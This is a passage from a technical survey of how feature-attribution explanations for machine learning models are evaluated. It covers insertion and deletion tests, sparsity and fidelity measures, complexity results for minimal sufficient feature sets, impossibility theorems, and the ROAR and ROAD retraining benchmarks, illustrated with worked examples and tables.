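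That equality holds only when both tests use the same blank, and Petsiuk and colleagues chose different ones. If pixels appear on a plain canvas, the outline of the restored region can mislead the classifier. An oval patch may look like a balloon. They used a blurred canvas for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges, and it gave every method a higher insertion score. They used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can guess what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. Their stated aim in deletion was to fool the classifier as quickly as possible, which is questionable because strange-looking patches can fool a classifier as well as the loss of evidence can.

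Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, covers random parts of the photograph thousands of times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the probability is high. They compared it with three others on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
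| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window (occlusion) | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Both tests rank the methods in the same order here, but they don't always agree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper heatmaps do better on deletion and more spread-out ones do better on insertion. A spread-out heatmap restores some secondary evidence early, which helps when the starting image contains almost nothing. The paper gives this as the reason RISE excels at insertion while its own method leads on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the early steps stay close to the real photograph.

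The table for ResNet50 has no random ranking. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) includes one in its insertion test on four classifiers, and the random ranking scored between 0.115 and 0.233. Occlusion scored between 0.115 and 0.154, worse than the random ranking on three of the four classifiers, although Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.662 for it. The two studies differ in several ways, and the starting image is probably an important one. Insertion areas from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers use the same starting image.

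The result also depends on where the test stops. The test usually continues until it has used every pixel, but *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Stopping early focuses the comparison on the features that a person would look at.

### Four ways to measure sparsity

If the input has n features and the explanation selects |S| of them, the usual measure is

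sparsity = 1 − |S|/n

For graphs, sparsity depends on what counts as a feature. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* counts edges, while *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* counts both nodes and edges. In a chain of six atoms joined by five bonds, an explanation consisting of two neighbouring atoms and the bond between them has a sparsity of 0.67 counting only atoms, 0.80 counting only bonds and 0.73 counting both.

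This formula needs a set of selected features. Three other measures use the full list of scores, without a cutoff, to describe how concentrated the scores are. In the film review, suppose the scores are the model's weights, with absolute values 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Entropy treats the scores as shares of a total. If pᵢ is the absolute score of feature i divided by the sum of all the absolute scores,

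entropy = −(the sum of pᵢ × ln pᵢ)

where features with a share of zero add nothing. It is zero when one feature has the entire total, and ln n when all n features have equal shares, so lower means sparser. The shares in the review are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is 1.04. An even split among 2.8 words would have the same entropy, since e^1.04 is about 2.8. *GStarX* uses this measure without taking absolute values, which works only if no score is negative, because a negative number has no real logarithm.

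*GStarX* reports an average entropy of 2.33 for its method's scores on the blood-brain molecules of BBBP. An even spread over all the atoms would have given 3.07, and an even spread over a quarter of them 1.69. The paper concludes that the scores are sparse. Converted in the same way as above, they are about as concentrated as an even split among ten atoms, in molecules that average 24, which still leaves a reader many atoms to examine.

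The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, is zero when all the scores are equal and approaches one when a single feature has everything. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest and call them a₁ to aₙ, with a total of A. Then

Gini index = 1 − 2 × the sum of (aₖ/A) × (n − k + ½)/n for k = 1, 2, …, n

The review's scores have a Gini index of 0.58. The highest possible value with six words is 0.83.

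Mass around zero measures how many scores are negligible. It divides every score by the largest absolute score, so that all of them lie between −1 and 1, and takes the share that lies within a distance r of zero. In the review, this share is half of the words when r is below 0.5, and five out of six when r is from 0.5 up to 1. The area under the curve of this share against r summarises it in one number, which is higher for sparser scores and is 0.67 here.

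These three measures can be as misleading as a short explanation. A method that gave the word "a" a score of one and every other word zero would get the best possible value on all three. They also ignore whether a word is evidence for or against the prediction, so "overlong" counts as much as "witty".

### Comparing methods at the same sparsity

Suppose two methods both rank "gorgeous" first and "witty" second, but one presents only the top word and the other the top two. Their comprehensiveness scores are 0.381 and 0.612, respectively, even though they rank the words identically. Comparing them at the same sparsity removes this difference.

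In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), Yuan, Yu and colleagues plotted Fidelity+ against sparsity for each method. Their own method, SubgraphX, explains a prediction with a connected piece of the graph. It begins with the whole graph, prunes it node by node in many ways, and scores the resulting pieces with the game-theory rule that SHAP uses. The researchers couldn't set the sparsity of every explanation exactly, so they compared the methods at similar sparsity levels.

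They ran six experiments with molecules, sentences represented as graphs, and artificial graphs. In five of them, SubgraphX's curve was clearly above the others at every level of sparsity. In the sixth, which used artificial graphs, it was slightly below that of PGExplainer, a network trained to predict which edges matter. Because the curves compare methods at the same sparsity, SubgraphX's success can't be explained by its simply selecting more nodes.

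Two other choices may have helped SubgraphX, however. PGExplainer and another competitor, GNNExplainer, score edges. Yuan and colleagues turned these scores into sets of nodes by taking every node attached to an important edge, so a single isolated edge uses up two nodes. When SubgraphX scores a piece of the graph, it sets the features of the excluded nodes to zero. The fidelity test removes nodes in the same way, so SubgraphX was optimising something close to what the test measures.

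Equal sparsity doesn't make different inputs comparable, as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out. At a sparsity of 0.8, an explanation contains five atoms of a 25-atom molecule and 20 of a 100-atom molecule. If the model relies on a group of five atoms in both, the explanation of the larger molecule must contain 15 irrelevant ones. Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove this problem, but the problem affects all methods alike if they explain the same inputs.

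That condition can fail for a method like SubgraphX, which doesn't rank all the edges and so produces explanations that can't be extended or shortened at will. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by comparing samples that happen to have similar sparsity. If the methods reach a given sparsity on different graphs, some of the difference in fidelity may come from the graphs.

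Comparing methods at the same sparsity also doesn't settle which of the two fidelity scores a method should aim for. *FlowX* (2022), which scores the paths along which information travels through a graph network, trains one version to find edges whose removal changes the prediction and another to find edges that preserve the prediction by themselves. It evaluates the first by Fidelity+ and the second by Fidelity-, so neither version needs to do well on both.

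### Merging the measures into one number

Fidelity curves become hard to read when there is one for each method, data set and model. *TVE* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2023) has 18 plots of fidelity against sparsity, one for each combination of three image classifiers, three data sets and two fidelity scores. It summarises each curve by the area under it from a sparsity of zero to one, which equals the average fidelity over all sizes of explanation.

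For Fidelity+, this area is the original probability minus the deletion area, provided that both tests use the same removal method. In the film review it is 0.881 − 0.378, or 0.503. The area doesn't show where on the curve a method does well. For example, suppose two rankings both end with "overlong". One begins "witty", "gorgeous" and has an area of 0.465, while the other begins "gorgeous", "a", "but", "witty" and has an area of 0.426. The first scores higher, but its one-word explanation, "witty", has a comprehensiveness of 0.150, compared with 0.381 for "gorgeous". For both rankings, more than 60% of the area comes from explanations that include more than half of the words, and few people would want to read explanations that long.

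Wang and colleagues kept the areas for Fidelity+ and Fidelity- separate. A single total would have hidden that LIME did very well on Fidelity+ and poorly on Fidelity- for one combination of classifier and data set.

*GStarX* multiplies instead. Its normalised fidelity is

m₁ = Fidelity+ × sparsity

and its normalised inverse fidelity is

m₂ = Fidelity- × (1 − sparsity)

The product m₁ gives sensible results in the film review, where "gorgeous" and "witty" together have the highest value. But nobody has justified the trade-off it sets between the two measures, in which a Fidelity+ of 0.8 at a sparsity of 0.5 counts the same as 0.4 at a sparsity of 1. The product is also misleading when Fidelity+ is negative. "Overlong" alone has a product of −0.060, and adding the three neutral words raises it to −0.024, even though they make the explanation less sparse.

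The paper then rescales m₁ and m₂ and takes their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers:

harmonic score = (1 + m₁)(1 − m₂)/(2 + m₁ − m₂)

When both m₁ and m₂ are zero, the score is 0.5. This happens when the explanation is the entire input, because its sparsity and Fidelity- are both zero.

The characterization score, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* describes, is also a harmonic mean, but it leaves sparsity out:

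characterization score = 2 × Fidelity+ × (1 − Fidelity-)/(Fidelity+ + 1 − Fidelity-)

For the film review, the three formulas give these results:

| Selected words | Fidelity+ × sparsity | Harmonic score | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0.317 | 0.568 | 0.552 |
| gorgeous, witty | 0.408 | 0.593 | 0.779 |
| all except "overlong" | 0.102 | 0.540 | 0.779 |
| all six | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
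| film | 0.000 | 0.484 | 0.000 |

The characterization score is the same for two well-chosen words as for those two words plus three fillers, and it is the same for the whole review as for "gorgeous" alone, so it is useful only for comparing explanations of equal size. Because it is a harmonic mean, a low score also doesn't show whether an explanation did poorly on Fidelity+ or Fidelity−. The score is not meaningful when Fidelity+ is negative.

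The harmonic score accounts for size, but it compresses the results into a narrow range. The best explanation in the table scores only 0.109 higher than the useless word "film". This is partly because m₂ multiplies Fidelity- by the size of the explanation, so failing the keep-only test barely lowers a short explanation's score.

*GStarX* ran each method at eight levels of sparsity, from 0.5 to 0.85, and reported the method's best harmonic score on each of six data sets. The paper's own method had the highest average, 0.573, followed by SubgraphX with 0.557. Three of the other four averaged between 0.484 and 0.495. Highlighting the whole graph always scores 0.5, so these three did worse than that even with their best level of sparsity on each data set. Taking the best of eight levels also means that the methods were not compared at the same sparsity.

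None of these combinations can replace reporting Fidelity+ and Fidelity- at a stated sparsity alongside a random baseline. But *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* shows that both scores, and a combination of them called Fid_Δ, often disagree with a formal definition of a good explanation.

### Names and signs that conflict

"Fidelity" can refer to opposite tests. Yuan and colleagues define it as the fall in probability after the explanation is removed. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* defines it as how close the prediction from the explanation alone is to the original prediction. Higher values are better on both tests, but an explanation can score well on one and badly on the other, as "gorgeous" would if the review also contained "superb" with a weight of +2.

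Fidelity+ and Fidelity- don't mean the same thing in every paper. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses "Fidelity+" for a test that starts with nothing and adds the highest-scoring features, and "Fidelity-" for one that removes them from the full graph. These tests resemble insertion and deletion, respectively, so the names are roughly the reverse of the usual ones. *GStarX* calls the keep-only score "Inv-Fidelity". *FlowX* warns that another paper's "Accuracy" is the accuracy version of Fidelity-.

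Whether a higher or lower score is better also varies. Lower is better for sufficiency as DeYoung and colleagues define it, but higher is better for Soft-NS, a later variant for text. Soft-NC is the corresponding variant of comprehensiveness. "Infidelity" measures the error in an attribution's predictions of how the output will change, so it is not simply the opposite of fidelity.

Descriptions of sparsity can also mislead. Yuan and colleagues describe it as the fraction of structures identified as important, but their formula gives the fraction left out. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* describes sparsity correctly but inverts the fraction in its formula. For an explanation with five of a graph's 20 edges, the printed formula gives a sparsity of −3 instead of 0.75.

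A reader can usually identify a fidelity measure by calculating its value when the explanation is the entire input. In that case, Fidelity- is zero, a closeness score is at its maximum, and Fidelity+ is the drop in the model's output when an empty input replaces the full one.

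## What theory says about small explanations that preserve a prediction

Most attribution methods give every feature its own score, which works badly when features interact. Two words are enough to show the problem. Suppose one model calls a review negative if it contains "dull" or "boring" (OR), and another does so only if it contains both "not" and "funny" (AND). Each outputs 1 for "negative" and 0 otherwise. A third model adds 0.5 for each of its two words. In each case the review contains both words, and the explanation selects one of them:

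| Model | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the OR model, either word is enough by itself, so deleting one doesn't change the prediction. In the AND model, deleting "funny" reverses the prediction, but "funny" alone isn't enough to produce the original prediction.

SHAP gives each word 0.5 in all three models. The output rises from 0 to 1 when SHAP adds the first word in the OR model and the second word in the AND model, so each word causes the rise in half of the orders. Integrated gradients gives the same scores if the OR and AND models are extended to fractional inputs as a + b − ab and ab. A reader who sees 0.5 and 0.5 therefore can't tell whether one word alone would preserve the prediction. A ranking is even less informative, because the two words are interchangeable and their order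 is arbitrary.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) measures how badly separate scores fit such a model. The paper is about designing networks whose outputs are sums of scores, but the arithmetic also applies to explanations. The error for a set of features is the difference between the sum of their scores and the rise in output when they are added to an empty input. In the AND model, if the words have scores a and b, the errors for the first word, the second word and the pair add up to |a| + |b| + |1 − a − b|, which is never less than 1. A single score for the pair, counted only when both words are present, has no error. The paper proves that a model that adds up m products of features needs at most m groups scored this way. The OR model needs three, with scores of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair.

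They also calculated the smallest possible total error for larger models and found that it grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. The number of subsets grows exponentially too, so a large total can still mean a small error per subset. When the sum of two overlapping products that they analysed has 12 features, scoring every feature zero gives a total error of 32 across 4,096 subsets.

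### Judging scores by their predictions

If no list of scores fits every removal, one can still ask which list fits best on average. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define

infidelity = E[(I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

Φ is the list of scores and I is a random list of amounts to subtract from the features. I·Φ is the sum of each amount times its feature's score, which is the fall in output that the attribution predicts. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. E averages the squared difference between the two over a distribution of I that the evaluator chooses.

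That choice determines which attribution is best. If a word that is present counts as 1, deleting it means subtracting 1, and the scores with the lowest infidelity are:

| Deletions tested | Best score per word, OR | Best score per word, AND |
|---|---|---|
| One word at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Always both words | any two that add up to 1 | any two that add up to 1 |
| First word, second word or both, equally often | 1/3 | 2/3 |

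The best scores have an infidelity of zero in the first two rows. In the third row, their infidelity is 1/9 for both models, because no pair of scores correctly predicts the effects of all three deletions.

Yeh and colleagues derive the best attribution in general:

Φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ × E[IIᵀ × IG(I)]

IG(I) is the average gradient on the straight line from x − I to x, and IIᵀ is a table of how much each pair of features changes together. The formula requires perturbations varied enough for the average table to have an inverse. Always deleting both words gives an average table with no inverse, so many pairs of scores tie in the second row.

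Several familiar methods correspond to the attribution with the lowest infidelity for some distribution of perturbations. For tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient. For deleting one feature at a time, multiplying the best attribution's scores by the feature values gives occlusion. The same multiplication gives SHAP for a particular distribution over sets of features. Comparing methods by infidelity therefore favours whichever method was built around perturbations similar to those used in the comparison.

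Yeh and colleagues also measure stability, by the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance. A method that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable but useless. The researchers found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually made it more stable and lowered its infidelity, provided the averaging was modest.

### Explanations as compression

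Infidelity takes no account of length. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, include it by treating an explanation as a compressed copy of the input. In compression, the rate is the amount of data kept and the distortion is the damage done by discarding the rest. Here, the rate is the number of features kept, and the distortion of a set S is

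D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²]

where y agrees with x on the features in S and has random values everywhere else. This resembles sufficiency, but it counts a rise in the output as an error too, and it averages over many replacements. The rate-distortion function R(ε) is the size of the smallest set with a distortion of at most ε.

Suppose each discarded word is present or absent with equal probability:

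| Words kept | Distortion, OR | Distortion, AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

When no distortion is allowed, the OR model needs one word and the AND model needs two, so this function distinguishes two models that get the same SHAP scores. But it doesn't show that "boring" would have worked as well as "dull". If a distortion of 0.125 is allowed, the smallest explanation of the OR model is empty, because random words produce the same output three times out of four.

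To apply this to real networks, Macdonald and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and discarding a feature with a score from 0 to 1, which sets how much of the original value to mix with noise. They then minimise

D(s) + λ × (the sum of the scores)

where λ is the price of keeping a feature. Their experiments used 50 handwritten digits and 50 colour photographs. They ran an insertion test from a random starting image and compared their method with layer-wise relevance propagation, SHAP, LIME and others. On the digits, its distortion fell fastest. On the photographs it fell fastest at first, but other methods did better once more pixels were back. The test measures nearly what the method minimises, so the early lead is unsurprising. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the method to any differentiable model, with examples from audio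 and urban simulations.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

The scores from 0 to 1 are a workaround, because nobody has a fast way to find the smallest set. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study models with on-or-off inputs and outputs. They call a set of features δ-relevant if keeping it and randomising the other features preserves the output with probability at least δ. Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is complete for a class called NP^PP when δ is at least ½ and below 1. Solutions to problems in NP, such as large logic puzzles, may be hard to find but are easy to check. Here even checking one set is hard, because the share of random replacements that preserve the output may be extremely close to δ.

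Sampling makes checking much easier. If the check only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall short by more than γ, then 2 ln 3/γ² random replacements give the right answer at least two thirds of the time. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 runs of the model, regardless of the number of features.

The search among sets remains hard, and settling for a roughly smallest set doesn't help. Keeping all d features is never more than d times too long. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above zero, unless P = NP. (That would mean every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, which few computer scientists believe.)

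The proof takes a logic formula and builds a model that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every one of a long list of extra features is on. If some assignment makes the formula true, a few features are enough to almost guarantee an output of 1. Otherwise, the explanation has to include most of the long list. Even a rough estimate of the smallest explanation's size would therefore be enough to tell whether the formula can be made true. The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models, but a method could still do well on particular ones, and trained classifiers may well be easier to explain than models built to encode logic formulas.

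Rankings are also limited because each explanation taken from one contains all the shorter ones. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if a review contains both "must" and "see", 0.7 if it contains "fine" but not that pair, and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with all three words, the best one-word explanation is "fine", with a sufficiency of 0.2, and the best two-word explanation is "must" and "see", with a sufficiency of zero. No ranking produces both, because the second explanation does not contain "fine". Even the best ranking can therefore do worse than the rate-distortion function at some sizes.

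Another method starts with the whole input and repeatedly removes the least useful feature, stopping when removing any one of the remaining features would change the prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this doesn't always leave a minimal set either. Suppose a model adds 1 for "lovely", subtracts 2 if exactly one of "not" and "bad" is present, and predicts "positive" for totals above zero. Given "lovely and not bad", the procedure removes "and", then stops because removing any other single word changes the prediction. But "lovely" alone is enough for the model to predict "positive". The procedure misses this because it would have to remove "not" and "bad" together.

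This happens because keeping more features can make the original prediction less likely. Bassan and colleagues prove that it can't happen when a single set of features is chosen for all inputs and the results are averaged over those inputs. The same procedure then always finds a set from which no more features can be removed. This helps with tables, where a column means the same thing in every row, but is of little use for reviews, where the seventh word of one is unrelated to the seventh word of another.

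A minimal explanation of a single prediction is a set of features that preserves the prediction and has no smaller subset that also does. Finding one is NP-hard even when the model is a decision tree and the set only has to preserve the prediction with a given probability. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) gives a relaxed definition that makes the problem tractable for trees.

Ordinary removal tests replace the removed features with a fixed baseline. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, prove that finding the smallest sufficient set is still NP-complete in this setting, and that approximating its size is about as hard as with random replacements. Finding the smallest set is harder still under a stricter requirement they consider, that no allowed change to the other features alters the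 prediction.

Their experiments show that whether a set of pixels preserves a prediction depends heavily on what replaces the other pixels. Anchors, an older method that searches for sufficient sets, selected about 9% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits. Those pixels preserved the prediction for 97.5% of images when an attack altered the other pixels within a small range, for 91.1% when the other pixels were random, and for 16.1% when they were all zero.

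Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output a sufficient set along with each prediction. During training, the network runs a second time on the selected features alone, and it is penalized if the prediction changes and for each feature it selects. On the digits, with the attack as the test, it selected 1.4% of the pixels and kept the prediction for 99.3% of images. On film reviews, with a mask token as the blank, it selected 29% of the tokens and kept 98% of predictions. SIS, another search method, did about as well with 23% of the tokens. On pairs of sentences, the trained network kept 96% of predictions and SIS kept 49%, but the trained network selected three times as many tokens. The search methods explained ordinary networks, whereas the new method explained networks trained to output sufficient sets, so the comparison can't show that the new method would find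 better sets for an existing model.

### What scores can't reveal about nearby inputs

People also use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan application. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can't answer such questions reliably. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

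- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary within some interval around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. The possible models must include ones that behave in any chosen way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition.

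Under these conditions, a user may try to use the scores to tell apart any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling. If the user recognises every model of the first kind with probability at least p, and every model of the second kind with probability at least q, then p + q is at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

The proof adjusts the model far from the input. Suppose the probability of approval depends only on a credit score, and is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.6 at the applicant's score of 700. Completeness then fixes the score's attribution at 0.4, whatever the probability does at other scores. It may rise steadily through 700 in one model, and in another peak at 0.8 for a score of 650 and be falling by 700. Raising the applicant's score would help in the first model and hurt in the second, even though the attribution is the same.

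Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties all at once. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which isn't complete, correctly detects whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. The theorem also doesn't imply that SHAP's top words do no better than random ones in a removal test. Such a test replaces features altogether, and completeness concerns that kind of comparison with a baseline.

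A worst-case theorem might matter little for networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

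Another difficulty arises when features carry the same information, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. Two training runs may then produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. Someone explaining one fixed model can give up the requirement that the ranking stay the same across models, but a regulator who expects the explanation to stay the same after retraining can't.

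Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model until the answer is clear. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try n random values within a distance δ of the present one and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, this never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect of that size with a probability of at least

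1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for 90% reliability. For ten features that may act together, the same reliability takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A removal test is also a query of this kind. One run shows the effect of removing "dull", whichever method picked the word, but a 20-word review has more than a million subsets to try.

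## Experiments that retrain or adapt the model to missing features

A model's score may fall in a removal test because evidence was lost or because the altered input is unlike the model's training data. Testing an unchanged model can't separate these causes. Since 2018, researchers have tried to solve this problem by training models on inputs with missing features.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much unfamiliar inputs can reduce a network's accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, classified 76.68% of the test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information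 needed for classification was therefore still in the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen any like them.

### Remove and retrain

The test that Hooker and colleagues proposed, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every photograph, in the training data as well as the test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
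3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training photographs and measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
4. Do this five times for each percentage and average the results.

The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the attribution, because a network trained with features missing should fail only when it lacks the information those features held. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. They included two rankings that ignore the model, a random one and one from a Sobel filter, which gives the highest scores to pixels on sharp edges.

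The methods they tested were all based on gradients. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of a photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance instead. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet after retraining:

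| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Sobel filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad on gradients | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

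Hooker and colleagues reported that the three basic methods did worse than random selection at every percentage, although in their full results guided backpropagation narrowly beat random selection on all three collections when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Plain SmoothGrad was no improvement, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random selection.

The basic methods did poorly partly because of how the researchers sorted the scores. They ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so strong evidence against a class came last. Squaring the scores, which ranks them by size regardless of sign, made all three methods slightly better than random. But squaring alone doesn't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared, and Hooker and colleagues didn't find an explanation. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects,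 while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

Popular methods also did poorly in a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported that when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP) chose which pixels to remove, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, did much better.

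Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping only the top pixels, so that higher accuracy is better. With 10% of the ImageNet pixels left, accuracy was 70.38% for integrated gradients, 63.60% for random selection and 53.38% for VarGrad on gradients. Integrated gradients now beat random selection, while VarGrad, one of the best methods on the removal test, did worse than random. The researchers considered the keep-only test easier and less informative, because most methods scored within a narrow range. But this reversal suggests that something other than attribution quality affected the results.

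### Whether retraining still tests the original model

ROAR computes attributions for one network but measures the accuracy of other, retrained networks. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper about choosing baselines for attributions, objected that ROAR therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, whereas removing features without retraining tests a particular model. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution highlights the snow, but a network retrained without snow can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, so its accuracy may hardly fall.

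Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model is a different one. They argued that if accuracy falls despite retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the evidence is weaker, because either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information.

An artificial data set in their paper, which they used to argue for retraining, also illustrates the objection. Each example has 16 features,

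xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random and the label depends only on whether z is above zero. The constant aᵢ is zero for 12 of the features, so only the other four contain any trace of z. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then removed the 12 features first, which they regarded as the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone, and they took this as proof that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

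The fitted model does rely on those 12 features, though. All 16 features contain the noise η in different amounts, so a feature that is pure noise is useful for subtracting the noise from the others, and the best linear fit will generally give it a non-zero weight. The ranking is a bad description of where the data set's information lies, but a much better description of the fitted model.

### The shape of the gap

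Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also found that the position of the removed pixels can reveal the answer to a retrained network. For example, if a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or right of a picture, a good attribution highlights the object, so the test paints over the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. A retrained network can then get every answer right from the position of the painted area, and the good attribution gets a very poor score.

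They described the problem with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed area and x′ the altered picture. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. The test should measure the first term on the right, which is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the shape is known. I(C; M) is the information the shape alone gives about the class. The last term cancels I(C; M) if the shape is hard to recover from the altered picture. When the filler is a single colour, a network can easily detect the gap, so the last term is close to zero and I(C; M) counts in full.

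Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the shapes of the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gap hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share an edge with it each get a weight of 1/6, and the four at its corners each get 1/12. If the edge neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the new pixel has a brightness of 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the averages.

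Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. When they filled the removed pixels with a single colour and retrained the model, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients did well in one order and badly in the other. With the averaged filler, the correlation rose to 0.61.

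Retraining also made little difference once the filler was less conspicuous. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were. ROAD therefore tests the original model without retraining, which also answers the objection in *GANMEX*. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

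Agreement between two removal orders doesn't prove that either ranking is right, since both could share a bias. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that affects both ROAR and ROAD. They first removed randomly chosen parts of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle of the same total area. With half the area removed, accuracy after retraining was 71.0% for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62.0% and 5.3%. Neither selection used information about the model, but a network can guess an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do for a whole head or wing.

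Song and colleagues then blurred the heatmaps of real attribution methods, which made the removed areas more compact. The blurring used neither the model nor the photograph, so it couldn't add information about how the model works. It still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Before blurring, the smoothness of the heatmaps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores between methods.

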